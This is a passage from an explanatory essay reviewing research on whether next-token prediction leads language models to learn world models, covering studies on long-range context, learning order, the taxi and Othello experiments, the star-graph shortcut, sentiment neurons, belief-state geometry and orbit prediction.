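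Some evidence suggests that text from far back helps models predict tokens throughout a document. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) compared predictions made with 2,000 to 64,000 tokens of context. Many tokens became easier to predict with more context, especially content words and the first piece of a word. Growing overconfidence may explain part of the improvement. Distant text can also help in simple ways, such as supplying an unusual surname for the model to repeat, so the result doesn't show that models were following the plot.

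Training text may contain too few examples in which the next word depends on much earlier text. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) suggests that this can bias models toward continuations that fit the nearby text, even when much earlier text supports a different one. In a mystery, such a model might favor whichever suspect the detective mentioned last.

### The order in which models learn

If training rewards different skills by different amounts, models should learn the more useful ones first. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network's knowledge and skills come in separate chunks, called quanta, which the network learns in order of how often they are useful. The paper uses this to explain why loss falls smoothly along a power law as models and datasets grow, with each tenfold increase in size removing the same fraction of the loss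 that remains above the floor. If the frequencies of the skills follow a power law, the loss will too, even though the network acquires each skill suddenly.

Suppose the second most useful skill comes up a quarter as often as the first, the third a ninth as often, and so on, and that every use saves the same number of bits. The first 100 skills then provide 99.4% of the possible savings, and the next 900 together provide about 0.5%. Nearly all of a large model's separate skills would affect only the last small part of the loss, much as Branwen thought. But a rare skill isn't necessarily a deep one, since it might be seeing through a false alibi or just remembering who kept goal for a minor football club in 1974.

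Beren Millidge wrote in 2026 that a model trained on ordinary web text learns forum styles and celebrity gossip before it learns any serious mathematics. He added that good models still often have a lower loss on difficult mathematics and code than on random web pages. Once a model has learned the structure of mathematical writing, the next line of a proof can be easier to predict than a blogger's choice of words.

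Michaud and colleagues confirmed their explanation of the power law on toy datasets. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, looked for a similar pattern in real text. They did more than 100 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion weights and up to 300 billion tokens of text, and tracked the loss on individual tokens in particular passages. A token's loss typically stayed high for a while, dropped within a fairly short period, and then levelled off. Because different tokens dropped at different times, the average loss fell smoothly. The same token dropped at about the same time in runs that started from different random weights, so the timing depends mostly on the text.

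On average, loss dropped earliest on tokens from books, papers and general web pages, later on mathematics, and later still on explicit reasoning and code. It also dropped later on rare tokens than on common ones, and later on tokens that needed a long context than on those a model could predict from the last few words. This suggests that a model would learn to predict a culprit's name very late. However, the longest-context category in this comparison included everything over 256 tokens, which could be a single page, and a decisive clue may be 80,000 tokens back.

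When a token's loss did drop, the size of the drop was almost the same for every kind of text, with a median of 0.806 for reasoning and 0.815 for general web pages. A skill that barely changes the average loss can therefore reduce the loss by a typical amount on the tokens that need it. Similarly, 3 bits is a large reduction for one name, even if it barely changes the average for the book.

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that the order in which a network learns depends on more than usefulness. They trained a network on equal numbers of arithmetic problems of each length from one to ten steps. They counted only the loss on the answer, so a correct answer to a ten-step problem counted about as much as one to a one-step problem. The network still learned the shortest problems first and the longest last, and the long ones remained much harder throughout training. If the same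 holds for fiction, a model would be slow to learn to solve mysteries even when trained only on mysteries, because working out the culprit's name takes many steps.

Skills can also interfere with one another. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) links a slowdown in learning to what it calls zero-sum learning, in which weight changes that improve predictions for some text worsen them for other text. This could especially affect a skill that comes up once per novel, because the model would train on a lot of other text before the skill came up again.

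Developers can change these rewards by giving some text more weight in training. When Wang and colleagues gave more weight to samples with many tokens that a model was about to learn, its loss on held-out text fell 11% faster. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (2025) comes closer to what a mystery requires. Its method compares the losses of two models, one given a long context and the other a short one, and gives extra weight in training to the tokens where the losses differ most. If the clues made a culprit's name easier to predict for the long-context model, this method would give that name more weight than an ordinary comma.

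## When does accurate prediction guarantee a world model?

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that, in a simple enough world, a model that is always exactly right about which tokens can come next must have recovered the rules behind the text. This is the best formal support for the idea that prediction requires a world model. But the proof doesn't cover a model that is only nearly right, and no training method guarantees an exactly right one.

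### Exact prediction

The theorem is about worlds that can be described as a deterministic finite automaton. An automaton has a finite list of states, and each state has a rule that fixes which tokens can come next and which state each one leads to. For example, an elevator in a three-story building starts on floor 1 and logs each move as "up" or "down". The states are the three floors. The only possible token is "up" on floor 1 and "down" on floor 3, while either is possible on floor 2. The log doesn't record floors, but anyone who knows the rules can work out that the elevator is on floor 2 after "up, up, down". Chess and street maps also fit this description, with far more states.

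A model recovers the automaton if, after every possible log, it can generate all the continuations that the elevator could really produce and no others. Since continuations can be any length, this seems to ask for much more than a correct next token. Vafa and colleagues proved that it asks for the same thing. A model m has recovered the automaton exactly when, for every possible log s and every token a:

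m(a | s) > 0 if and only if a is possible in the state that s leads to

A continuation is possible only if each of its moves is possible at that point, and a model can generate it only if it gives each of those moves a probability above zero. So a model that is exactly right about which moves are possible at each step can generate all the possible continuations and no others. After the log "up", for example, the continuation "up, up" fails at its second move because the elevator is already at the top, and an exact model gives that move a probability of zero. Conversely, a model that is exactly right about every continuation is also right about every next move, because a single move is itself a continuation.

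The theorem's condition requires a model to be exactly right only about which next tokens are possible. Suppose the elevator goes up from floor 2 nine times in ten. A model that gives "up" a probability of 1% still meets the condition. This makes the theorem much less useful for Sutskever's example. When the detective is about to name the culprit, every suspect's name is a possible next token, so a model could meet the condition without any idea of who did it. A model with exactly the right probabilities would do better, but the hash example shows that no bounded predictor can produce those probabilities for some texts.

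The theorem also covers only a model's predictions, so it doesn't tell us how the model computes them. Two networks could make identical predictions even if one recounts the whole log each time and the other keeps track of the current floor. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can look back at any earlier token. Next-token training therefore doesn't push them to keep a compact summary of the current state.

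Examples alone also cannot guarantee an exact model. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) cites a 1967 result that no learner can recover every automaton exactly from sample sequences. Under reasonable assumptions, a learner can still be sound, meaning it produces only valid sequences, though perhaps not all of them.

### Nearly exact prediction

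Now suppose the building has 100 floors. Both moves are possible on 98 of them, so a model that ignores the log and always gives each move a probability of 1/2 is right about what is possible on 98% of the floors, even though it doesn't track where the elevator is. Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a model that always gives every column a probability of 1/7 picks a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it encodes nothing about the board.

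An elevator can go either up or down from both floor 40 and floor 50, so the two floors allow the same next moves. But it can go down 40 times in a row only from floor 50. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about automata, guarantees that some sequence of moves distinguishes any two states of an automaton with no redundant states. The shortest such sequence may be long, and a test of single tokens will then miss the difference.

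Vafa and colleagues therefore built two tests that use longer continuations. They treat a continuation as accepted if each of its tokens has a probability above 1%, because real models give every token at least a tiny probability.

The compression test takes two different logs that lead to the same state, such as "up" and "up, up, down". The model should accept the same continuations after both. The researchers sample 30 continuations after one log, and the model fails for that pair if it rejects any of them after the other.

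The distinction test compares two logs that lead to different states, using the shortest continuations that separate them. Recall is the share of these continuations that also separate the logs under the model. Precision is the share of the model's separating continuations that actually separate the states. The model that always gives each elevator move probability 1/2 accepts every continuation, so it scores perfectly on compression but has zero recall.

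### The taxi experiment

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to networks trained on directions for driving around Manhattan. They took the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides and computed routes between them, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave the origin, the destination and a list of compass directions such as "north" or "southwest". One network learned from 2.9 million shortest routes. Another learned from 31 million routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly changed the length of each street to imitate traffic. A third learned from 91 million random walks, in which each turn is chosen at random.

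The networks did very well on the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their next turns were legal. They produced valid routes between 96% and 99% of the time for pairs of places they had not seen in training, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. Probes could also identify the current intersection from the networks' internal numbers with at least 91% accuracy.

The new tests gave much worse results. The researchers then added detours by replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones, and checked whether it still reached the destination along real streets.

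| Training routes | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | Detours at 1% of turns | Detours at 10% | Detours at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

They also tried to draw the map implied by each network's directions by fitting streets to 6,400 of its routes. They used real streets wherever possible and added a false one only when a route required it. The map from the random-walk network contained streets labeled northwest that ran east, and others that would have had to pass over neighboring streets. Occasional errors alone don't explain this, because when the researchers randomly corrupted correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

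The networks trained on shortest routes predicted well without a usable map. Their training did little to reward learning one, because a shortest route never includes a legal but pointless turn. A network trained only on such routes can't distinguish a pointless turn from an impossible one, and the difference doesn't affect its predictions until someone forces it off the route.

The evidence on the random-walk network is less clear. With detours at half of all turns, it still produced valid routes 97% of the time, which is hard to do without knowing a lot about the streets. The compression test is strict, since one bad continuation in 30 counts as a failure, and a token can fail because its probability is 0.9% after one log and 1.1% after another. Balogh and Jelasity criticize the arbitrary threshold for this reason. The network may also have needed more training. Vafa and colleagues used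 a single pass through the data, and Teoh and colleagues found that performance was still improving at that point. With six passes, ordinary next-token training reached 0.65 on the compression test and produced 85% valid routes with detours at three quarters of the turns.

Games show the same dependence on the data. In Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's pieces by surrounding them, Vafa and colleagues compared a network trained on championship games with one trained on randomly generated games. The championship network scored 0.00 on compression, and the random-game network scored 0.98. When they replaced a quarter of the moves with random legal ones, the championship network finished 1% of its games without an illegal move, while the random-game network finished 97%. So next-token training can produce a nearly perfect model of a small world if the data covers that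 world thoroughly. Most human writing is more like the championship games, because people write with a purpose.

Even training on random games leaves gaps that an opponent can exploit. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 chess networks and tricked all of them into making illegal moves. One network, trained by next-token prediction on 10 million random games, made an illegal move in 17% of games when its opponent played the moves that the network itself considered most likely. That rose to 97% when the opponent chose legal moves to make an illegal reply more likely.

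Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on a puzzle closer to detective work, in which statements such as "A is sitting in seat 1" gradually narrow down how three people are arranged in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of statements left the same arrangements open, it often accepted a further statement after one set and rejected it after the other, and its compression score was 0.21. Since GPT-4 could reach the right answer without treating equivalent evidence alike, correctly naming a culprit would be weak evidence that a model had kept a consistent picture of the suspects. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and later ones may do better.

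### A shortcut in training

Even when a good predictor exists and a network could easily carry it out, training may not find it. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, demonstrated this with a path-finding task. The graph is a star, with several arms that lead away from a central point. Here is one with two arms:

7 → 3 → 9 → 1 → 5

7 → 4 → 2 → 8 → 6

The network receives the eight connections in random order, along with the start, 7, and the goal, 5. It has to write the path 7, 3, 9, 1, 5. A person could easily find this path by working backwards from the goal. Only 1 leads to 5, only 9 leads to 1, and only 3 leads to 9, so the first step from 7 must be to 3.

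During training, however, a network always receives the correct earlier tokens, a method called teacher forcing. When it predicts the 9, it already has the 3, so it only needs to find the connection that starts at 3. It can predict the 1 and the 5 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. The cheat doesn't work for the 3, because two connections start at 7.

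The networks trained on 200,000 such graphs until they fitted them perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they found the right path about half the time with two arms, a fifth of the time with five and a tenth with ten, which is no better than picking an arm at random. The results were similar for a small transformer, the larger, pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different design. When the researchers started a network on a random arm, it nearly always followed that arm to the end, whether or not the goal was there.

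With two arms, a network that guesses the first step has a loss of 1 bit on that step, although the entropy floor is zero. In the encrypted rock-paper-scissors game, the loss also stays high despite an entropy floor of zero, because decryption is infeasible. The two-arm task, however, requires only a few look-ups.

This is hard to learn because the network must learn all of those look-ups together. If it could try ten different operations at each of four steps, there would be 10,000 combinations, and one that got three steps right would predict no better than one that got them all wrong. The rest of the path could have taught the network to make the look-ups one at a time, but it already predicts those tokens using the shortcut. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that, once a network has perfected the shortcut, finding the right path is at least as hard as learning to tell whether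 a string contains an odd or even number of 1s, which transformers are notoriously bad at learning.

Two changes to the training supported this explanation. In one, Bachmann and Nagarajan reversed the answer to 5, 1, 9, 3, 7, which made every step a single look-up, and accuracy rose to nearly 100% on almost all the graphs. In the other, called teacherless training, they replaced the earlier steps of the answer with a meaningless token, so the network had to work out the whole path from the graph. GPT-2 Large then scored about 98% or better on four of six types of graph and zero on the other two, while the smaller networks nearly always failed. On the type of graph where the researchers tracked individual steps, GPT-2 Large learned the later steps first, much as a person would work backwards from the goal.

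### Plot twists

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that something similar happens with novels. In their example, the writer had to plan the explanation for a betrayal before writing the betrayal itself. Alex and Bob are friends who want to defeat an evil king. Bob suddenly turns on Alex and loses. As he dies, he reveals that he was a double agent who attacked on the king's orders and lost on purpose. He also passes on secrets that allow Alex to defeat the king.

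During training, a network reads the betrayal before the explanation, so it can predict the explanation from events it has already seen. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that it would therefore never learn that the explanation shaped the betrayal, and would treat betrayals as things that simply happen in stories. However many novels it read, it would write arbitrary twists and then improvise contrived reasons for them. They call this conjecture speculative and did not test it.

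The comparison with the star graph is imperfect, because the graph task gives the goal at the start and only one first step is correct. A novel's first chapters don't reveal its ending and could lead to many different twists, so even a perfect predictor would have some loss on the betrayal. A network could also pick up the connection in the forward direction, by learning which kinds of betrayal tend to turn out to be acts of loyalty.

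The conjecture is also more about writing mysteries than solving them. In Sutskever's example, the clues come before the name, so the model has to infer the name from text it has already read and doesn't have to plan ahead. But the star graph is still a reason for caution about his argument, because it shows that a network can predict most of a text easily and still fail completely on the one token that requires several steps of inference, with no help from the rest of the text.

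### Can ordinary training find the plan after all?

The most direct reply is that the star graph is an unusually bad training task. Frydenlund (2025) showed in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* that small changes make it learnable with ordinary next-token training. For example, it was enough to hide some of the earlier steps at random, mix arms of different lengths, or sometimes make a point partway along the arm the goal. Each of these changes gives the network easier versions of the problem, so it can learn one look-up, then two, and so on. Several of them leave the shortcut available, so the shortcut can't fully explain why training fails on the original task.

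Frydenlund concludes that the conjecture about stories is unfounded, or at least extremely limited. That seems too strong, since Frydenlund didn't test stories either and all the methods stopped working as the graphs grew. But the explanation is encouraging for Sutskever's argument. Ordinary text requires inferences of many lengths, from resolving a pronoun in one step to spotting a false alibi in several, so a language model gets the mixture of easy and hard cases that the original star graphs lacked.

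Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how many steps ahead networks can look without that mixture. They trained each network on arms of a single length and asked only for the first step. A small transformer learned to look three steps ahead but not four. GPT-4o, a far larger model, looked five ahead after further training. GPT-5.4, which they could test only with worked examples in the prompt, reached seven. Scale helped much more with the number of arms than with their length.

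Two further results suggest that the networks mostly have trouble discovering the method. Some models that had learned to look five steps ahead could then look up to eight steps ahead, even though training directly on arms of six, seven or eight steps taught them nothing. And when Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the backward search, the models needed only 20 updates to their weights to solve graphs that required 20 steps. A current assistant that reasons in writing before it answers can therefore go well beyond this limit, but a model that has to name the culprit immediately can't write out its reasoning first.

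### Predicting more than the next token

Other researchers have changed the training objective, most simply by making the network predict several upcoming tokens at once. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used half a million examples of star graphs with two arms. Accuracy stayed at 50% with ordinary training but reached 100% when the network predicted one extra token. They proved, for a very small transformer, that the extra prediction causes one layer to learn to find the goal, which lets the next layer trace the path back from it. Predicting seven tokens at a time also raised accuracy from 10% to 87% on a standard logic problem, in which the network must assign true or false to each variable to make a long formula true. On an arithmetic puzzle, accuracy rose only from 60% to 65%. Developers already use multi-token prediction,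 for example in the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.

Several papers vary the training. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) trains a network to rank upcoming tokens. Of the methods it compared, only this one perfectly solved star graphs with five arms of length five. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) keeps the usual objective but inserts a piece of the later path into the training text as a stated subgoal. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the question about plot twists. It uses simple abstract tasks that reward finding new connections, like those in a pun or an analogy. Models trained on next-token prediction memorized too much, while those trained to predict many tokens at once produced more varied and original results.

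Teoh and colleagues' next-latent prediction aims directly at a world model. After each token, a transformer has a list of internal numbers from which it computes the probabilities of the next token. A small second network takes this list and the actual next token and predicts the list one token later. Training adjusts the transformer to make this prediction possible, which pushes it to put everything it needs into the list instead of looking back through the text. Developers can discard the second network after training.

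Teoh and colleagues proved that if both kinds of prediction are perfect, the list is a belief state, meaning it contains everything in the earlier text that helps to predict the later text. Their proof is similar to Vafa and colleagues'. One can compute the probabilities of the next token from the list, then compute the next list from that token and the current list, and so on to the end of the text. Perfect next-token prediction alone doesn't guarantee that the list is a belief state.

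On star graphs the method scored close to 100%, including on graphs with seven arms, where the other methods failed. On the taxi data it scored 0.71 for compression, compared with 0.65 for ordinary training. With detours at three quarters of the turns, it produced valid routes 95% of the time, compared with 85% for ordinary training. Its map of Manhattan still had some false streets. In networks trained on 2.7 million very simple children's stories, probes could predict words up to 20 tokens ahead better from the method's internal numbers than from those of ordinary training.

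For language models of 1.3 billion weights, the benefits were small. Average accuracy on a set of standard tests rose from 58.8% to 59.2%, while perplexity on the main test text got slightly worse, from 10.5 to 10.9. In the taxi experiment, every network chose legal next turns about 100% of the time, yet some had learned the city better than others. A developer can therefore sometimes lower next-token loss without making the world model more coherent, or the reverse.

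### What the text leaves out

Even a perfect predictor of text can't learn a fact that makes no difference to the text. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares a language model's training data to the view from a camera. The camera stands for everything that happens between the world and the training text, including what people notice, what they choose to write down and post, and what developers collect and filter.

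In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a camera watches a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera that shows it still in place, the footage looks the same as if nothing had happened. A model could predict every frame perfectly and be unable to distinguish the theft from an undisturbed vault.

Probability theory makes the limit precise. Let A and B be two ways the world might be. Reading a text changes the odds between them as follows:

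P(A | text) / P(B | text) = [P(text | A) / P(text | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

If A and B make every text equally likely, the first fraction on the right is always 1, so reading text never changes the odds. The automaton theorem has the same limit, because it only guarantees distinctions that affect which tokens can follow.

But the formula also shows that weak evidence can add up. A passage that is twice as likely under A as under B doubles the odds of A over B, and ten independent passages of this kind multiply the odds by 1,024. To this extent, Sutskever is right that a network can learn about color from text alone. The only things it cannot learn about at all this way are those that leave no trace in the text.

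What counts as a trace depends on what people record. Teoh and colleagues mention the astronomer Ptolemy's Earth-centered system, which predicted positions in the sky accurately but implied that the Moon was sometimes twice as close as at other times. A model trained only on the Moon's positions could learn a similar system and predict them accurately. Measurements of the Moon's apparent size would expose the mistake, because the Moon never looks twice as wide.

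Hubinger and colleagues think that large models have to represent the world as well as the author of a text, since what people write depends on what is happening around them. But they expect a model to represent a writer's immediate surroundings in some detail and distant events only roughly, because each further detail improves the predictions less.

Some questions about a novel can't be answered from its text. If an author privately decides that an old man's death in chapter 2 was a murder, but writes the book exactly as if it were natural, no reader or model can find out. In Sutskever's example, by contrast, the author plants clues to the culprit and then prints the name. Models also learn from these printed names. If publishers cut the last chapter from every mystery, a model could still learn to predict the remaining chapters as well as anyone can, but it would lose the most direct evidence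 of which clues pointed to the murderer.

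## What do trained predictors turn out to represent?

Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a world model, so researchers have looked for world models in trained networks. They have found readable information about the mood of a review, the position in a game and the hidden state of a random process. Some networks clearly use this information to predict, but the evidence that it carries over to new tasks is much more mixed.

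### The sentiment neuron

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) describes the small network that Sutskever gave as an early example of prediction leading to understanding. It learned from 82 million Amazon reviews that nobody had labeled as positive or negative. Unlike a transformer, it reads one character at a time and stores everything it retains about the text in 4,096 numbers, which it updates after each character.

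One of the 4,096 numbers turned out to track whether a review was positive or negative. A simple cutoff on that number separated positive from negative film reviews on another website, IMDb, with 92.30% accuracy. A classifier that used all 4,096 numbers scored 92.88%, so that one number held nearly everything the network retained about sentiment.

The network also used this number to generate text. When the researchers held it at 1, the network wrote favorable reviews ("Best hammock ever!"). At −1 it wrote mostly complaints, though some contained a kind sentence. What the network had learned also helped with new tasks. A simple classifier trained on the network's internal numbers reached 91.8% on a standard test of sentences from film reviews, above the previous record of 90.2%. The method was more limited on Yelp reviews of businesses, where accuracy hardly improved after about ten labeled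 examples and a classifier that counted common phrases did slightly better.

The sentiment neuron therefore meets all three standards of evidence (encoded, used and transferable), as long as the new task also involves reviews. The main doubt is that sentiment is easy to detect. An older method based on counting words and short phrases scored 91.87% on the IMDb reviews, so the neuron may do little more than add up pleasant and unpleasant expressions. The result fits Sutskever's claim that people's feelings leave traces in text and that a predictor will pick them up, but working out who committed a murder takes more than detecting sentiment.

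### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change color. A disc can change color many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who owns which square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on the move lists of 20 million Othello games, in which both sides chose legal moves at random. The training data included neither the rules nor the board. In new games, Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorization doesn't explain this result, because the error rate was still only 0.02% for another network whose training data left out every game that began with one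 of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games.

To test whether the network represented the board, they trained probes, as Karvonen later did for chess. After each move, a probe predicted what was on every square from the 512 numbers inside the network at a given layer (one stage of the forward pass).

Linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of the numbers, were wrong about at least 20% of squares. Two-layer probes can combine the numbers in more complicated ways, and the best was wrong about only 1.7%. On an untrained network, the same kind of probe was wrong about 26%. But as the book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also mentions, the network might store only the moves, and a powerful probe might work out the board from them.

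In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) removed most of this doubt. They probed the same network for whether each disc belonged to the player about to move, rather than for its color, and linear probes got 99.6% of squares right. The two descriptions contain the same information, but the color that counts as "mine" changes every turn, and a linear probe can't make that switch.

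Researchers then asked whether the network uses its internal board to predict moves. Suppose a row contains one of the player's own discs, then an opposing disc, then an empty square. The player can move to the empty square because this traps the opposing disc. Now suppose a researcher edits the network's internal numbers so that they represent the opposing disc as the player's own. On the internal board, the move no longer traps anything in that row. A network that relies on this board should stop predicting the move, unless another line makes it legal.

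Li and colleagues changed one disc in each of 1,000 positions and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal ones it missed. By this standard, the network averaged 2.68 errors per position before the edit and 0.12 after it. On boards that no legal game could produce, it averaged 0.06 errors after the edit, so it wasn't just recalling familiar positions. Nanda and colleagues used a simpler edit, adding the list of numbers that their probe associated with "mine" or "yours", which left an average of 0.10 errors.

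Othello-GPT therefore encodes and uses the board, as Karvonen's chess network does. From about the middle of a game, however, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. This happened more often towards the end, when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. Edits to the encoded board still worked in these positions, so the network seems to combine the board with simpler methods.

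### Beliefs about hidden states

The moves in Othello determine the board completely, whereas the clues in a mystery leave the reader with several suspects, and each new clue makes some of them more likely. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks represent this kind of uncertainty.

One of their examples is a process that writes 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats this forever. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first bit is 1. It could be the fixed 1, or a random bit that happened to be 1, and the first possibility is twice as likely. The reader should now give a probability of 2/3 to a random bit coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0. If the next bit is also 1, it can't be the fixed 0, so it must be the random bit,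 and the reader knows the position exactly. These probabilities over hidden states are the reader's belief state, and the rule for updating them after a token x is:

new belief in state j ∝ sum over all states i of [old belief in i × P(x, then j | i)]

The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled so that they add up to 1.

Different beliefs can lead to the same prediction. After "01", the next bit must be the random one. After "10", the next bit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases the next bit has a 1/2 chance of being 0 or 1, but the probabilities for later bits differ. A network that kept only its next-token probabilities would lose this difference.

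Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on two other processes. The first has three hidden states and produces the letters A, B and C. When they plotted all the beliefs an ideal reader could have as points in a triangle, the points formed a fractal. They used a linear probe to find the same fractal in the network's internal numbers, and it disappeared when they shuffled which belief belonged to which text.

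The second process produces two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Its ideal reader has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit. The researchers measured the distances between the network's representations of these beliefs and compared them with the distances between the true beliefs. The two sets of distances matched with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. Differences in the next-bit probabilities explained the network's distances much less well, with an R² of 0.31. So the network had kept distinctions that helped it predict later bits but not the next one.

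This result gives some precise support to Sutskever's remark about the reality that produced a token, which Shai and colleagues quote and call natural but not formal. It also fits Yudkowsky's point that predicting text can take more than writing it, since the process needs only five hidden states, but an ideal predictor must distinguish 36 beliefs about which state it is in.

The evidence shows only that the networks encode the beliefs. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the networks use them to update their predictions, and none of the processes they studied had more than five hidden states. For ordinary language, a complete belief state would need far more numbers than a network has, so a language model could represent only a compressed version, and the experiments don't show what that version would leave out.

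### Planets without Newton

Johannes Kepler predicted the planets' paths by describing them as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network that predicts orbits learns anything like Newton's law.

They simulated 10 million solar systems, wrote each one as a sequence of positions, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then trained the network further to predict the force on a planet, which by Newton's law is:

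F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. They trained the network on forces from thousands of solar systems and then searched for the formula that best matched its predictions. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) and didn't depend on distance. When they did the same with a simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities, they recovered Newton's law all five times.

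The network's skill at predicting orbits therefore did not transfer to predicting force. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the training data contained very little information about m₂, which casts some doubt on the test. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by giving the network two force values from each test system, enough to work out the combined effect of the masses. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the formula was again wrong.

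*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to the tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. At the start of training, the network has no information that interval 3,500 is next to interval 3,501. Liu and colleagues could recover the coordinates from the trained network's tokens with an R² of only about 0.86, too rough to calculate distances accurately.

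They then trained their own networks on plain numbers instead of tokens and added noise to the earlier positions to make the predictions more stable. What these networks encoded depended on how many positions they were given. With 100 positions, probes could read the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.998, but the force only at about 0.9. With just the last two positions, which are enough to work out the planet's location and velocity, the force had an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse about 0.9.

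The networks that encoded ellipses were further from Newton's explanation but predicted better, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Sutskever's argument depends on prediction requiring some representation of what produced the data, and an ellipse may satisfy that. But better prediction doesn't always lead to the explanation most useful for other tasks. Liu and colleagues only used probes, so they showed that their networks encoded the force, but not that this would transfer to the tasks the original network had failed.

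### Collections of local rules

A network can represent the board accurately without computing it as a person would. Researchers who traced individual neurons in Othello-GPT found that it computes the board with many separate rules, each for one small area. One neuron, roughly, marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's when the opponent has just played on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. This rule doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. It is also sometimes wrong, because the discs on those squares may not allow a capture, and later layers then have to correct the mistake.

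The network chooses legal moves in a similar way. The game has 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. In three of the later layers, the researchers found neurons that detected about three quarters of these patterns very accurately. Switching off one of these neurons usually lowered the probability of the move it supported by only a percentage point or two, which suggests that the network relies on many overlapping rules. The researchers could not rule out that it also contains a single compact algorithm.

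The network's design may explain part of this. A person would update the board after every move, but a game can last 60 moves and Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it can't make that many updates in sequence. Local rules, like the gliders in the Game of Life, may be a reasonable solution for a bounded predictor. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) reports that the directions representing different squares and colors share structure, which is some evidence that the network represents the board as more than a list of unrelated squares.

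Local rules don't contradict the editing experiments, since the network can compute the board state with many local rules and still use the result. But they matter for the stricter definition that Millière and Buckner describe, which requires a world model to be consistent across the whole domain. Rules that are each right most of the time can fail at the same time in a position that was rare in training.

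In Harvard's *Does AI understand?*, Vafa similarly argues that AI models in general memorize countless rules and apply them as well as they can. The taxi experiment is the main example. Vafa accepts that language models can also answer questions they have probably never seen, such as how to stack a marble, a beach ball, a stove pot and some grass. The orbit study cites earlier work in which language models did arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than one general method.

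### Facts that follow from other facts

A world model should let a network work out unstated facts. If it learns that Tom's parent is Mary, for example, it should be able to infer that Mary's child is Tom. Detkov and Thomson (2026) tested this in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, using artificial worlds of 1,024 states. In one of them, the actions "left" and "right" always undo each other. They withheld 10% of the steps for one action, but each missing step followed from others that the network saw. If "left" leads from state 2 to state 1, "right" must lead from 1 back to 2.

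They compared two ways of training networks on the same paths. In the ordinary method, the network is given every state. In the other, which they call compositional, it is given the starting state and the actions but has to keep track of the states in between. Both kinds of network learned the training steps perfectly. On the missing steps, the compositional networks averaged 96% and the ordinary ones less than 1%, across worlds with three kinds of rule.

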